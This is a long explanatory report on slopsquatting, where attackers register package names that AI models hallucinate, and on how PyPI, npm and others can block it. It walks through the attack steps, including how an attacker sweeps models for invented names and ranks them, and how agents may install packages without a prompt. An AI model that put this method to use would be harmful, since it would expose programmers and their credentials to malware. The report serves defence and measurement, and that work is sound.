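# Third parties that absorb the predictable failures of AI models

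## What goes wrong, and who can stop it

AI models repeat some of their mistakes, so many users get the same wrong answer. When that answer is the name of something anyone can register, such as an unclaimed web domain or an unused software name, an attacker can register it and wait for people to follow the model's advice. The company that trained the model can prevent this, but so can public software stores, browser makers, app stores and source code hosts. These companies and organizations usually built neither the model nor the product running on it, but the harm often has to pass through their services, where they can block it.

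On 14 January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name react-codeshift on npm, the main public store of JavaScript software. Nobody had ever published a package under that name, but Eriksen counted 237 code repositories (project folders on hosting sites such as GitHub) that already contained instructions to install it. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name to a single change on 17 October 2025, which added 47 AI-written "skills" to a public repository, apparently without human review. A skill is a text file of instructions for an AI agent, an application that can carry out the steps of a task itself, such as installing software. At least two of the 47 included an instruction to run react-codeshift. Eriksen attributes the name to a language model that combined the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and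 react-codemod.

The figure of 237 counts copies, possibly all of a single original mistake. Nearly all the repositories were direct duplicates of the first. One user had pasted the file into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese. None of the projects was prominent. After Eriksen registered the name, the package got about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because security scanners and mirror sites fetch every new package. Downloads of unwanted packages then fall to zero, but this one kept getting one to four a day, which Eriksen attributed to agents following the skill files. That is an inference, because download counts don't distinguish an agent from a person who pasted in the command. The package was a placeholder and harmed no one.

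### Models, registries and install commands

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a given text, piece by piece. It produces the name of a software package the same way it produces any other word, and it has no list of real packages to check unless the product around it supplies one. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that the model produces this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such errors persist because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as an exam does when a blank answer scores nothing. A hallucinated name is a name the model made up, under which nothing legitimate existed. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models from 2025 and 2026 and found that between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages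 they mentioned did not exist.

Programmers rarely write all their own code and instead build on packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that other people have published on a package registry. Python's registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm, and together they hold about five million package names. Anyone with an email address can add another, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov notes. To fetch a package, a programmer or an agent types `pip install` or `npm install` followed by its name. An installer program (pip for Python, and one also called npm for JavaScript) then looks up the name in the registry and downloads whatever package has it. By default, the installer cannot check whether this is the package the user intended.

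Installing a package can run its author's code as well as copy files. Some packages need preparation on the user's machine, such as compiling parts written in another language. Installers let the author supply a script to do this, but nothing limits the script to that task. PyPA's *Secure installs*, a page of the official pip documentation, warns that pip by default "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". The risk lies mainly in packages that arrive as source code. *Use “pip install” safely* explains that these may run a setup script during installation, and that a user can tell pip to accept only pre-built packages.

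npm ran such scripts automatically until July 2026. Version 12 of the installer runs them only if the user has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026); GitHub, the code-hosting company, also runs npm. Several popular packages need their scripts, so users can GitHub notes, re-enable them by approving specific ones.

That closes one route but leaves two others open. The command in the react-codeshift skills was `npx`, which is designed to download a package and run its program in a single step, even if a stranger wrote it. Harmful code can also sit in the body of a package and run when the programmer's own project loads it. In August 2026 someone published more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours, and OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reports that they used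 no install script.

### Six steps of an attack

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that a model has hallucinated, to reach people who follow the model's advice. Churilov divides the attack into six steps, using a scheme from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues. The attacker only needs to be able to publish a package, and doesn't need access to the model developer's systems or the victim's machine. Different parties can interrupt the attack at different steps.

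1. The attacker puts a large number of programming questions to one or more models and notes which packages in the answers do not exist. Churilov estimates the cost of a sweep like the study's own, nearly 200,000 answers, at about $1,160. The model developer could watch for such sweeps. The questions look like anyone's programming questions, though, and no developer can observe what people ask a model that they have downloaded and run themselves.

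2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of the names, which costs nothing. This step belongs to the registry. It can refuse the name, reserve it, inspect the upload, or remove the package once someone reports it.

3. A programmer asks the same model, or a related one, for code. The request is perfectly ordinary and there is little in it to stop. The application maker, meaning whoever built the coding assistant or other product on top of the model, can at most arrange for the assistant to look up real packages before it answers.

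4. The model gives the hallucinated name. The model developer can try to train the fault away, and whoever runs the model can check names as they appear: *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring them during decoding, the stage at which the model produces its answer. Timing matters here. Before the attacker registers the name, a simple check that the package exists will catch the mistake. Afterwards the package does exist, and the same check lets it through.

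5. The installer program fetches the attacker's package. Here the user can decline, the application maker can require permission before an agent installs anything, the installer program can warn, and the registry can stop serving the file. `npx` does ask before it installs a package, a precaution that its makers added because people mistype names. But the question shows only a name and a version number. Eriksen, in *npx Confusion*, points out that it omits who published the package and when. According to the documentation of npm, the program also assumes the answer "yes" when no interactive terminal is attached, so an agent working in the background may never meet the question.

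6. The code runs on the victim's machine, where it can typically read whatever the programmer can read, including passwords and access keys. An installer program that withholds install scripts can prevent or delay this. The user or the application maker can also confine the work to an isolated environment with nothing worth stealing in it.

The registry is unusual in that, at the second step, it can act before there is a victim and protect the users of every model with one decision. This matters because the models' mistakes overlap. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, so a developer that stopped its own model from inventing them would still leave users of the other four exposed. But the registry can't see the conversation. It receives only a name and some files, which need not show that an AI model has been recommending the name to users.

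### The human version of the same trick

Attackers were registering wrong package names long before language models wrote code. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for someone to make that typo. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas gives the example of crossenv, which an attacker published on npm in 2017 to catch people looking for cross-env. The term "slopsquatting" is modeled on "typosquatting". Willison (2025) quotes a definition by the programmer Andrew Nesbitt, who called slopsquatting "the AI brother of typosquatting" and credited the name to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

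Typosquatting relies on a person mistyping a package name, which a careful person can catch by rereading the command. When a model supplies the wrong name, a programmer may type it exactly as given, so rereading the command doesn't reveal the mistake. Attackers can also research a model's mistakes more easily than human typos, because they can ask a model the same question a thousand times for a small fee but can't cheaply test a thousand programmers.

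npm already rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones, which helps against typing errors because a mistyped name is close to the real one. A name invented by a model, like react-codeshift, can loosely resemble two real packages without being close to either. But 54 of Churilov's 104 shared names were one character edit away from a registered package, so defences against typing errors may also catch some of the models' errors.

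Humans can also write down a wrong name and spread it. Eriksen's wider search, which included the react-codeshift case, found 128 unregistered npm names that documentation or code referred to. Eriksen registered them, and they were downloaded 121,539 times between July 2025 and January 2026. Three names accounted for 79 percent of those downloads, and each appears to be a tool's short name used in place of its package's longer name, a mistake people can make without AI. The downloads are good evidence that people and machines will install an unclaimed name they find in instructions, but poor evidence of how often a model was to blame.

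In early 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models repeatedly recommended a Python package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, by Durnas's account, and Alibaba had copied the faulty install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

Proving that a criminal has done the same is harder, because a package doesn't show why its author chose the name. Durnas's example is unused-imports, a malicious npm package whose name a model might well give instead of the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports. It was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, but Durnas concedes that the attacker's intention can't be proved. The August 2026 campaign is weaker evidence, despite the word in OpenSourceMalware's headline, because OpenSourceMalware acknowledges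 in the article that the names may be random. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes names assembled from recurring words such as "bigops" and "bnpl", which sounds more like the output of a name generator than a list of models' mistakes. In a registry check, Churilov did find one hallucinated name that someone had registered with malware after the models produced it. Within six months, people had registered about 1 percent of all the hallucinated names in that study, with or without malware.

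### Which failures an outsider can prepare for

Most AI model errors are useless to a squatter. A model that always gives the wrong year for a battle is predictable in the everyday sense, but its error gives an attacker nothing to register. Here, a failure counts as predictable if it recurs, people outside the model developer can observe it, and it points to something an attacker can acquire.

*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that models recommending agent skills repeated particular invented names in up to 7.8 out of 10 attempts, and that models from different families independently invented the same names. An attacker who claimed the 500 most common names would have covered 57 percent of the false recommendations in one of the paper's experiments.

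Asking a model is usually enough to observe the failure. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who picks a currently popular repository or skill, asks models to fetch it, and counts which wrong answer comes up most. In the paper's main example, a user tells a coding assistant to copy a repository called librepods from GitHub. The full address also needs the owner's account name, which the user has not given, and the model fills in a wrong one. Sometimes even asking is unnecessary, because the mistake already appears in public files. Eriksen found react-codeshift by searching such files.

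The last condition fails more often than one might expect. Four of Churilov's 104 shared names begin with @ember, which belongs to the organisation behind the Ember software project. All five models invent these names, and anyone can discover that they do. But npm doesn't let people register names under anyone else's prefix, so squatters cannot exploit this mistake.

Such rules are one example of a defence by a third party, an organisation that built neither the model nor the application but can block the harm. Third parties include package registries, browser makers, operators of address filters, skill marketplaces, app stores and code hosts. The same organisation can have different roles in different cases. GitHub is a third party when another company's assistant sends a programmer to npm, but an application maker when its own assistant, Copilot, does so.

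These organisations did not cause the failures, and many offer their services for free. Who pays for the defences, and who should? The people who can discover a model's recurring mistakes often cannot block them, and a list of those mistakes is as useful to an attacker as to a registry. How does the knowledge reach those who can act on it? And if outsiders reliably absorb the damage, does the developer still have enough reason to fix the model?

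## Predicting which names a model will invent

Defenders can list a model's hallucinated names in advance by asking the same wide range of programming questions an attacker would, preferably many times and with several models. They then rank the names missing from the registry by how often they appear. The list depends a good deal on how they carry out each step.

### From questions to a list

The questions should resemble what programmers ask, because a name is worth blocking only if ordinary requests lead a model to invent it. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) took half of their questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, choosing the most upvoted ones on 240 topics. For the other half, they had a language model turn the official descriptions of popular packages into programming requests. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) instead inserts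 tasks into fixed templates, including a request for five libraries that can do the task.

Churilov reused both halves of Spracklen's questions in 2026, and the machine-written half produced hallucinated names at about twice the rate of the other half. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes HFuzzer, an automated search tool by Zhao and colleagues that generates varied programming tasks, and notes that it drew out more distinct invented names than an earlier tool of the same kind. New questions keep turning up new names, so no list of them is complete.

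Package names are also hard to identify from code. Only 7 percent of the output in Spracklen and colleagues' study contained an install command. Most code names its packages only in import lines, where the name can differ from the one used to install the package. For example, a Python programmer installs PyYAML but writes `import yaml`. Spracklen and colleagues therefore also asked each model which packages its code needed. Python's built-in modules can also be mistaken for hallucinated packages, because they work without any package from the registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models and reports that 24.7 percent of the Python packages were hallucinated on average. Counting built-in modules as missing would have raised that figure to 32.3 percent.

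The lookup has to establish whether the package existed when the model named it. Spracklen and colleagues used copies of the registries' name lists from January 2024. They counted any hallucinated names that attackers had already registered by then as real, so their rates are a lower bound. Churilov checked the live registries with two independent methods on two consecutive days, and treated a name as missing only if all the checks agreed. For packages that existed, Churilov compared the creation date with the time of the model's answer.

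A model that invents a name once may not invent it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced a hallucinated name and put each to the same model ten more times. The name came back all ten times in 43 percent of cases and never came back in 39 percent. A list made in one pass therefore mixes names the model tends to repeat with names it rarely produces, and only the repeated ones are much use to an attacker. Models also invent names when the randomness in their word choice is switched off. The eight models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* still hallucinated 19.3 percent of their Python packages when they always picked the likeliest continuation.

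Guessing the names without querying a model works poorly. Of the 76,489 distinct Python names that Spracklen and colleagues collected, only 13 percent differed from a real package's name by two characters or fewer, and nearly half differed by at least six. Almost none were names of packages that no longer existed. About 9 percent were real JavaScript packages that the models had suggested to Python programmers. Guessing from the npm catalogue would have caught those, but the catalogue also contains millions of names that no model confuses with Python ones.

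### Ranking the names

Spira and colleagues devised a ranking formula for GitHub addresses, and it carries over to package names. Someone puts the same question to each model a fixed number of times and works out each name's share of that model's answers. The score is the average of those shares over all the models, with a zero for any model that never gives the name:

score = (share in model 1 + share in model 2 + … + share in model M) / M

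Suppose two models each answer a question 100 times, and their answers include three names, A, B and C, of packages that do not exist. Model 2 gives one of these names in 70 of its answers and names a real package in the other 30.

| Name | Model 1 | Model 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 0 of 100 | (0.60 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.30 |
| B | 35 of 100 | 45 of 100 | (0.35 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.40 |
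| C | 5 of 100 | 25 of 100 | (0.05 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.15 |

B ranks first, even though A is the most frequent answer from any one model. B would be the best single name for an attacker to register or a defender to block. Using shares instead of raw counts keeps a model from dominating the ranking just because it was questioned more often. If model 1 had answered 1,000 times in the same proportions, A would have led B by 600 to 395 in raw counts.

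The score is the chance that a user who is equally likely to use any of the models will meet the name. This average can hide large differences between models. In Spira and colleagues' test, the wrong address librepods/librepods scored 57 percent across six models, yet Claude Opus 4.5 gave it in at most 2 percent of its answers. The formula also covers only one question at a time. To rank names across thousands of questions, a defender would have to weight each question by how often people ask it, which an outsider can only guess. Spira and colleagues dealt with this by choosing repositories that were popular at the time.

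### Rates in 2024 and 2026

Spracklen and colleagues used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples. The samples included 2.23 million package names, and 19.7 percent of those packages did not exist. The average was 5.2 percent for the commercial models, all of them OpenAI's, and 21.7 percent for open models, which anyone can download and run. They presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 but had chosen the models in January 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. The rates also depend on the method. Lanyado's earlier test found rates of 24.2 percent for GPT-3.5 and 22.2 percent for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and 4.1 percent for GPT-4.

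In April 2026, Churilov asked each of five newer models the same questions once and got 199,840 answers. The results count each reference to a package in an answer as one "mention", so a name that appears in ten answers counts at least ten times.

| Model | Hallucinated mentions | Share of all package mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1,098 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1,407 | 4.09% |
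| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 1,625 | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 1,251 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | 982 | 5.02% |

The best of Churilov's five models is about level with GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, which invented names at a rate of 3.59 percent. The clearest change is in the open models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model Churilov tested, has a rate within the range of the commercial models. In 2024 the models invented more names in JavaScript than in Python, but all five of Churilov's models did worse on Python.

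Churilov paid most of the $1,160 in model fees personally. DeepSeek's share was $11. All five models invent the 104 shared names, so $11 was enough to collect them all, but the other four models were needed to distinguish them from names that only DeepSeek invented. Churilov did not repeat the questions, so the study has to rely on agreement between models instead of repeated runs. A defender who wanted both could rerun only the questions that had produced a hallucinated name. A little over 5,000 answers contained one, so ten reruns of each would cost roughly $300 at the same prices.

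Older figures from this study still circulate, including 127 shared names and rates of up to 6.1 percent. Churilov replaced them in November 2026, mainly for two reasons. Earlier versions compared the names with lists from 2025, so they counted packages registered since then as missing. They also treated correct import lines as package names (the PyYAML problem), and this mistake alone accounted for 26 of the supposedly shared names. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth. Churilov also dropped an estimate that outsiders could register 53 of the shared names, without replacing it.

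The corrections matter to anyone who would block names from such a list. Of the names that the earlier versions counted as hallucinated, 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them, so blocking those names would have produced false positives.

Churilov's results do not cover small open models, models retrained for a special purpose, compressed copies that people run on their own machines, agents that look things up before they answer, or anything released after March 2026. Small models can invent names much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters named about 101,000 packages, and nearly half were hallucinations. Even the rates for the five tested models may be too low, because Spracklen's questions have been public since January 2025 and could have been in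 the training data.

### What a blocklist would cover

Churilov's five models invented 2,282 distinct names between them. The 104 shared names are 4.6 percent of these but account for 42 percent of the hallucinated mentions (2,699 of 6,363). A shared name came up 26 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for any other name.

The list could also include the 128 names that exactly four of the five models invented, each of which must have at least four mentions. It would then have 232 names, about a tenth of the total, and cover at least half of the hallucinated mentions. The remaining 2,050 names average at most about 1.5 mentions each, so adding them would increase coverage much more slowly.

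This fits with a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, in which 81 percent of the distinct hallucinated names were each produced by only one model. The few names that models share come up repeatedly. Churilov suggests that this overlap may occur because the models learned from the same tutorials and documentation, some of which call a package by an informal name, and because they extend a naming pattern to packages that do not follow it.

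A short list is therefore well worth having, because it keeps the names that reach the most people away from attackers and is small enough for someone to check every entry by hand. An attacker could still register names from the long tail, but would need about 15 of them to get as many mentions as one average shared name. The tail is too long to list and grows with every new set of questions, so stopping those names requires a defence that works without knowing them in advance, such as a check when someone publishes or installs a package.

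The 42 percent figure is probably slightly too high, because the same answers were used to choose the names on the list and to measure how much they covered. It also gives every question equal weight, although programmers ask some far more often than others, and it counts mentions rather than installations. Squatters can't register four of the shared names, the @ember ones, and the other 100 cover 40 percent. Python users would get nearly all of the benefit, since Python packages account for 92 percent of the shared names' mentions.

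A list of names is useful only if it comes out before people register them. By November 2026, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names. Excluding one shared name, the median registration came 89 days after 30 April, and the earliest came 13 days after. That start date is two days after the last model answers. A registry that took two months to act on Churilov's list would still have acted before at least half of these 24 registrations.

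### The registry's log of failed requests

Registries can also predict names from their server logs, without querying a model or paying model fees. When someone tries to install a package that does not exist, the installer requests it from the registry and gets a "not found" (404) error. The registry's servers can log the requested name. Eriksen got this error in July 2025 when running mikro-orm-esm, a command from the documentation of MikroORM, a database tool. npm had no package of that name. Thousands of these errors for one name would mean that many people or agents were trying to install it.

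Such a log measures demand directly, so there is no need to guess what people ask models. Names that come up in popular requests appear more often, and the log includes the effects of models that no researcher has tested. But it does not show why anyone asked for a name. The cause might be a model, a typing error, or old documentation, as with mikro-orm-esm. A badly configured machine might also have looked in the public registry for a company's private package. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, told The Register, in *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025), that counting the attempts due to hallucinations is difficult and probably impossible without more transparency from the companies that provide the models. A registry could partly address this by comparing its log with a list of names that models have invented. A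 name that appears in both is at least a good candidate for blocking.

The registry's operator, which for npm is GitHub, can see the full log, but outsiders can see much less. PyPI's *BigQuery Datasets*, the documentation of its public data, lists one table of file downloads and one of package descriptions. A package that does not exist has neither, so hallucinated names do not appear in either table. PyPI used to offer a public table of requests for project pages, the step at which an installer would discover that a name is missing. Python Infrastructure's *PyPI Download Statistics Not Updating* (2021) records that staff were still filling that table in December 2021, but the current documentation does not mention it.

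A public log of failed requests would give attackers a list of names that people are already trying to install, including the names of companies' internal software, so there is good reason to keep these requests private. Without a public log, the practical way for an outsider to measure demand for a missing name is to register it and count the downloads, as Eriksen and Lanyado did.

Registries also know which names they have removed for carrying malware. Churilov found that the five models still suggested at least 23 of those names, so removed names are a useful addition to any list of predictions.

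### Who does the monitoring

Outsiders do most of the visible work. University researchers produced the 2024 baseline, and *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* extends the measurements to another programming language. A single independent researcher ran the largest recent test of leading models. Security companies do much of the rest. Lanyado, then at Lasso Security, compiled an early list from 2,500 questions in five programming environments, according to *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* measures hallucination rates in coding agents. DepScope's *AI Hallucination Corpus* is a public list that its makers say they update daily from real traffic, but it has only 162 entries across 18 package ecosystems, including 20 for PyPI and 13 for npm.

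Registries mostly get involved later. PyPI's security staff reviewed Churilov's list after receiving it. In the summer of 2025, someone used many new accounts to create 1,525 empty projects on PyPI. Many may have been named after commands that belong to popular packages, a gap much like the one Eriksen found on npm. The projects did no direct harm, but the names were already taken when PyPI stopped accepting new registrations from the email domain involved, a response described in its *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025).

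As far as public documents show, neither PyPI nor npm regularly questions models or turns its failed requests into a list of likely targets. They may do so privately, and would have reason not to publicize it. If they don't, prediction is left to people who can neither see the demand nor block the names, as the registries can, and who mostly publish one-off studies. Such studies go out of date quickly. Even during Churilov's week of testing, DeepSeek's service began to identify itself as a different model, so the company may have replaced the model being tested before the study was finished.

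## Package registries that refuse or reserve names

A registry can prevent slopsquatting by refusing to register the hallucinated name. PyPI and npm already refuse some names automatically, under rules their staff wrote mostly with human typing errors in mind. Both can also block individual names by hand. On PyPI, at least, these measures stop more hallucinated names than people often assume.

### How PyPI decides on a name

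People created more than 130,000 projects on PyPI in 2025, according to PyPI (2025). That is over 350 a day, so software makes the first decision. PyPI's code is public, and it puts each new name through six checks:

1. The name may contain only letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores.
2. It must not match a module in Python's standard library, the code that comes with Python itself. PyPI introduced this rule in 2017, as the news site LWN reports.
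3. Nobody may already hold it. PyPI ignores capitals and treats dots, dashes and underscores as the same character, so My_Tool and my-tool are one name. A user can hold a name without having published anything under it.
4. It must not be on the administrators' list of prohibited names. The example in PyPI's *Common questions* is requirements.txt. Programmers often type `pip install requirements.txt` when they mean `pip install -r requirements.txt`, which installs every package on a list stored in a file of that name.
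5. It must not be too similar to an existing name. PyPI removes dots, dashes and underscores from both names, changes every i or l to the digit 1 and every o to 0, and looks for a match.
6. It must not look like a common typing error for one of the 200 projects that other packages rely on most.

The fifth check blocked a programmer from publishing a library called pygim. The name passed the first four checks, but the fifth changes the i to a 1, which gives pyg1m. PyPI already had a project called PyGLM, which also becomes pyg1m. The error message did not name PyGLM. In *"too similar" error with namespace project*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, another participant first guessed that the conflict was with pygmy.

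The same rule lets huggingface-cli through because that name becomes hugg1ngfacec11, while the real package, huggingface_hub, becomes hugg1ngfacehub. The rule catches look-alike characters, but here the model got a whole word wrong.

The sixth check may not refuse suspicious names, since PyPI says only that it detects and flags them. In May 2026, participants in the forum thread *Typo squatting on PyPI* found projects called nuumpy, panadas and jupter. Those may be older than the check, but one participant also set up publishing for a new project called automta, the real name automat with its last two letters swapped.

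A PyPI administrator replied that these lookalikes were not malware and that most would stay. The administrator judges such projects by "what they are today, not what they may become". So PyPI is more willing to refuse a suspicious name than to remove one that is already registered, and a prediction is most useful to it before anyone registers the name.

### npm's rule and its placeholders

npm introduced its own similarity rule in 2017. It removes the punctuation from a new name and refuses it if an existing package then has the same name. Under npm's *New Package Moniker rules*, the existence of react-native rules out reactnative and react_native, and jsonstream rules out even js-on-stream. Eriksen's react-codeshift becomes reactcodeshift, which matches neither jscodeshift nor reactcodemod, so npm accepted it. In its documentation npm adds that it can detect imitations of popular package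 names and block them, but it doesn't publish its criteria.

npm often keeps a name away from attackers by publishing a tiny package of its own under that name, called a security holding package. Some of these packages occupy names that an earlier package no longer uses, and others replace malware. According to Durnas, npm has now replaced unused-imports, the suspected slopsquatting package, with a holding package.

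People and machines install these placeholders in large numbers. npm's *fs* placeholder had 1,921,378 downloads in a week, and its *http* placeholder had 320,979. Nobody needs to install either one, because both names belong to modules built into Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The placeholder for *typecript*, a misspelling of *typescript*, had 7,938. An attacker who held any of these names would have had a steady supply of victims, though the counts don't show how many of the downloads began with an AI model.

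PyPI's bans and npm's placeholders both stop attackers from registering a name. A banned name stays missing from PyPI, so `pip install` fails and the user learns at once that something is wrong. An npm placeholder, however, installs without an error, so an agent that checks only whether a package exists will treat the name as a good one.

### Do similarity rules miss hallucinated names?

Of the 104 names on Churilov's list of shared names, 54 are one edit (a single character added, removed or changed) away from a registered package. Those 54 account for 1,571 of the models' 2,699 mentions of shared names. This seems to contradict Durnas, who writes that hallucinated names have nothing to be "similar to" in npm's protection system, a point that other accounts of slopsquatting often make.

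But neither registry refuses every name within one edit of another. PyPI refuses a name that differs from an existing one only by a hyphen, but it will normally accept one that changes a t to a d in the name of an obscure package. Some of the closeness is also coincidence. PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so a short name is likely to be close to an existing one. Of the 104 names, 81 are within two edits of an existing name, and Churilov abandoned that measure because it is so uninformative.

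In April 2026 Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security staff and to Socket, a security company. PyPI replied that outsiders could still register 41 of the Python names, and that its prohibited list and its rules for comparing names blocked the rest. Churilov later counted 121 Python names on the list, so about two thirds were already closed to attackers.

Churilov has since dropped 33 of the 121 names, mostly because they came from correct import lines, and PyPI did not say which 41 were open. But even if all 41 are among the remaining 88, the other 47, more than half, were closed. PyPI's answer doesn't separate the similarity rule from the prohibited list, so nobody outside PyPI can tell how many names each one blocked.

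The result for npm is much worse. Socket judged 12 of the 18 npm names registrable. Of the other six, four were the @ember names, one belonged to an existing package, and one was a placeholder. Churilov later removed the last two from the list, leaving 16. Five of the 12 are one edit away from a registered package's name, but Socket still considered them open. Socket cannot run npm's unpublished checks, though, so npm might refuse some of them.

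Durnas's claim is therefore about right for npm, going by this small sample, but it would be wrong for PyPI. The PyPI result is fortunate because most mentions of shared names are of Python packages. Both results are weak evidence about the other 2,178 names in Churilov's data, which no registry has reviewed.

### Names that once carried malware

The models still suggest at least 23 package names that were once used for malware. Thirteen are on npm, which had replaced the packages with placeholders before Churilov queried the models. Nobody can register those names unless npm releases them. The other ten are on PyPI, where the packages no longer exist. Churilov does not say whether PyPI has prohibited the names.

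These should be the easiest names to ban, because the registry can prohibit each one when it removes the package.

Removing a harmless package leaves a similar gap. When an owner deletes a project, PyPI releases the name to any other user. A model trained on older tutorials that mention the project may keep recommending it. Churilov also found 15 npm names whose packages are no longer published, two of which also have malware records.

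### Closing off a whole family of names

Bans and placeholders deal with one name at a time, while a namespace reserves every name that begins with a certain prefix. On npm, the prefix is called a scope and starts with @, as GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) explains. Only the owner of a scope can publish under it.

Models often invent names inside scopes that someone already owns. When asked in Churilov's test for a tool to diagram a database, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested @dbml/sql-to-dbml. In code for monitoring software, Claude Haiku 4.5 used @opentelemetry/auto. Neither package exists, but both scopes have owners, so an attacker can't publish either one. The four @ember names account for 148 of the 209 mentions of shared npm names. For the names that all five models invent, scopes have protected npm's users far better than the similarity rule.

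Scopes don't protect names without a prefix, such as react-codeshift. If the model invents the scope itself, an attacker could try to claim it by opening an npm account with that name, because every npm user gets a scope that matches their user name.

PyPI has no scopes, but *PEP 752* (Lev, 2024) proposes letting organizations reserve name prefixes on Python registries. (A PEP, or Python Enhancement Proposal, is the usual way to propose a change to Python or its tools.) A registry would refuse a new project whose name began with a reserved prefix, unless the project belonged to the organization that held the prefix or that organization had opened the prefix to others. Existing projects would keep their names. A companion document, *Implicit namespace policy for PyPI* (Lev, 2024), covers how PyPI would apply the proposal. *PEP 752* was still a draft in June 2026.

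In *PEP 752*, a forum thread about the proposal, a supporter argues that a reserved prefix protects users who "can at least type the first word correctly". It also stops an attacker from registering a name that an AI model invents using a company's prefix, but not one that the model makes by joining two ordinary words. In another *PEP 752* thread, an opponent objects that reserved prefixes would place corporations above volunteers and make more work for PyPI's administrators.

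### The SquatGuard episode

Some prefixes, such as mcp-, have no natural owner. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Many unrelated programmers start their package names with mcp-, and a model can easily invent another such name.

In May 2026 two volunteers, working under the name SquatGuard, began registering such names on PyPI to keep attackers from getting them. They published mcp-verify and mcp-tool-check on 4 May and, according to PyPI's release feed, mcp-quarantine on 6 May. The PyPI page for *mcp-verify* (2026) begins "This is a defensive registration", tells visitors that an AI hallucination may have sent them there, and directs them to a well-known list of security risks in applications built on language models. It also describes the package as an interceptor that sets suspicious content aside and "attempts to clean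 up the agent environment".

One of the two presented the project on Python's forum, in *Slopsquatting for the common good*. The volunteers wanted to act before attackers noticed the opportunity, and said they were open to an institution taking over the names. They argued mainly that newcomers needed protection, because large companies were spending millions to persuade people with little technical skill to adopt habits that experienced programmers know are dangerous. Many of these people were encountering PyPI for the first time, and the volunteers also wanted to teach them something if possible.

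The replies were mostly critical. In the most popular one, a commenter told the volunteers to ask PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names instead, and warned them that they were breaking PEP 541, the registry's policy on names. The commenter had once tried well-meant mass registration too, and had got the same answer. Another participant pointed out that anyone with a legitimate mcp- project would now have to ask the volunteers for the name, and that an attacker could pose as the owner of such a project. This participant also suggested building a tool that checks an agent's packages against lists of allowed and blocked names.

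Others thought the volunteers were solving the wrong problem. One wrote that hallucinated names were the responsibility of "vibe coders" (people who let a model write their software), not PyPI. Another noted that names outside the mcp- group carry the same risk. They thought that newcomers should learn not to run untrusted code from the internet and should "not assume PyPi is safe", and that shielding them from their mistakes only encourages bad habits.

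The advice about habits is sound for a person who reads a package's name before installing the package. It helps less when an agent chooses and installs the package by itself, which was a large part of the volunteers' worry.

The policy objection is fairly strong. PyPI's *Name Retention*, which contains the rules of PEP 541, treats a project as name squatting, and subject to removal, if it "has no functionality or is empty". SquatGuard's packages supposedly do something, so the rule as written might not cover them. But PyPI also has a form for reporting users who register many projects to reserve their names, with no exception for good intentions. Such an exception would be hard to make, since an administrator can't tell from many near-empty packages what their owner plans to do next.

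A ban is also safer because it leaves no account for an attacker to take over and puts no code on anyone's machine. SquatGuard users have to trust a stranger's package that is described as a way to clean up their agent's environment, and an attacker could easily write the same description.

Victor's *SK-CSIRT identified malicious software libraries in the official Python package repository, PyPI* describes how two volunteers, Benjamin Bach and Hanno Böck, registered many risky names, including urllib2, an old standard-library module. An earlier study had counted about 4,000 downloads of a package by that name in two weeks. PyPI now prohibits standard-library names, so volunteers no longer need to register them.

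In *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry*, a PyPI administrator asked for this kind of help, inviting an outsider to email lists of likely typing errors because the administrators had no way to generate them. Lists of hallucinated names could help in the same way. In the same discussion, the owner of Microsoft's defensive registrations defended placeholders because they can explain why a name is unavailable. That person also suggested letting people register a name and a description without a real package, perhaps with a friendly error message for anyone who tries to install it. This would combine the safety of a ban with the explanation that SquatGuard was meant to give.

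### What a refusal costs a legitimate author

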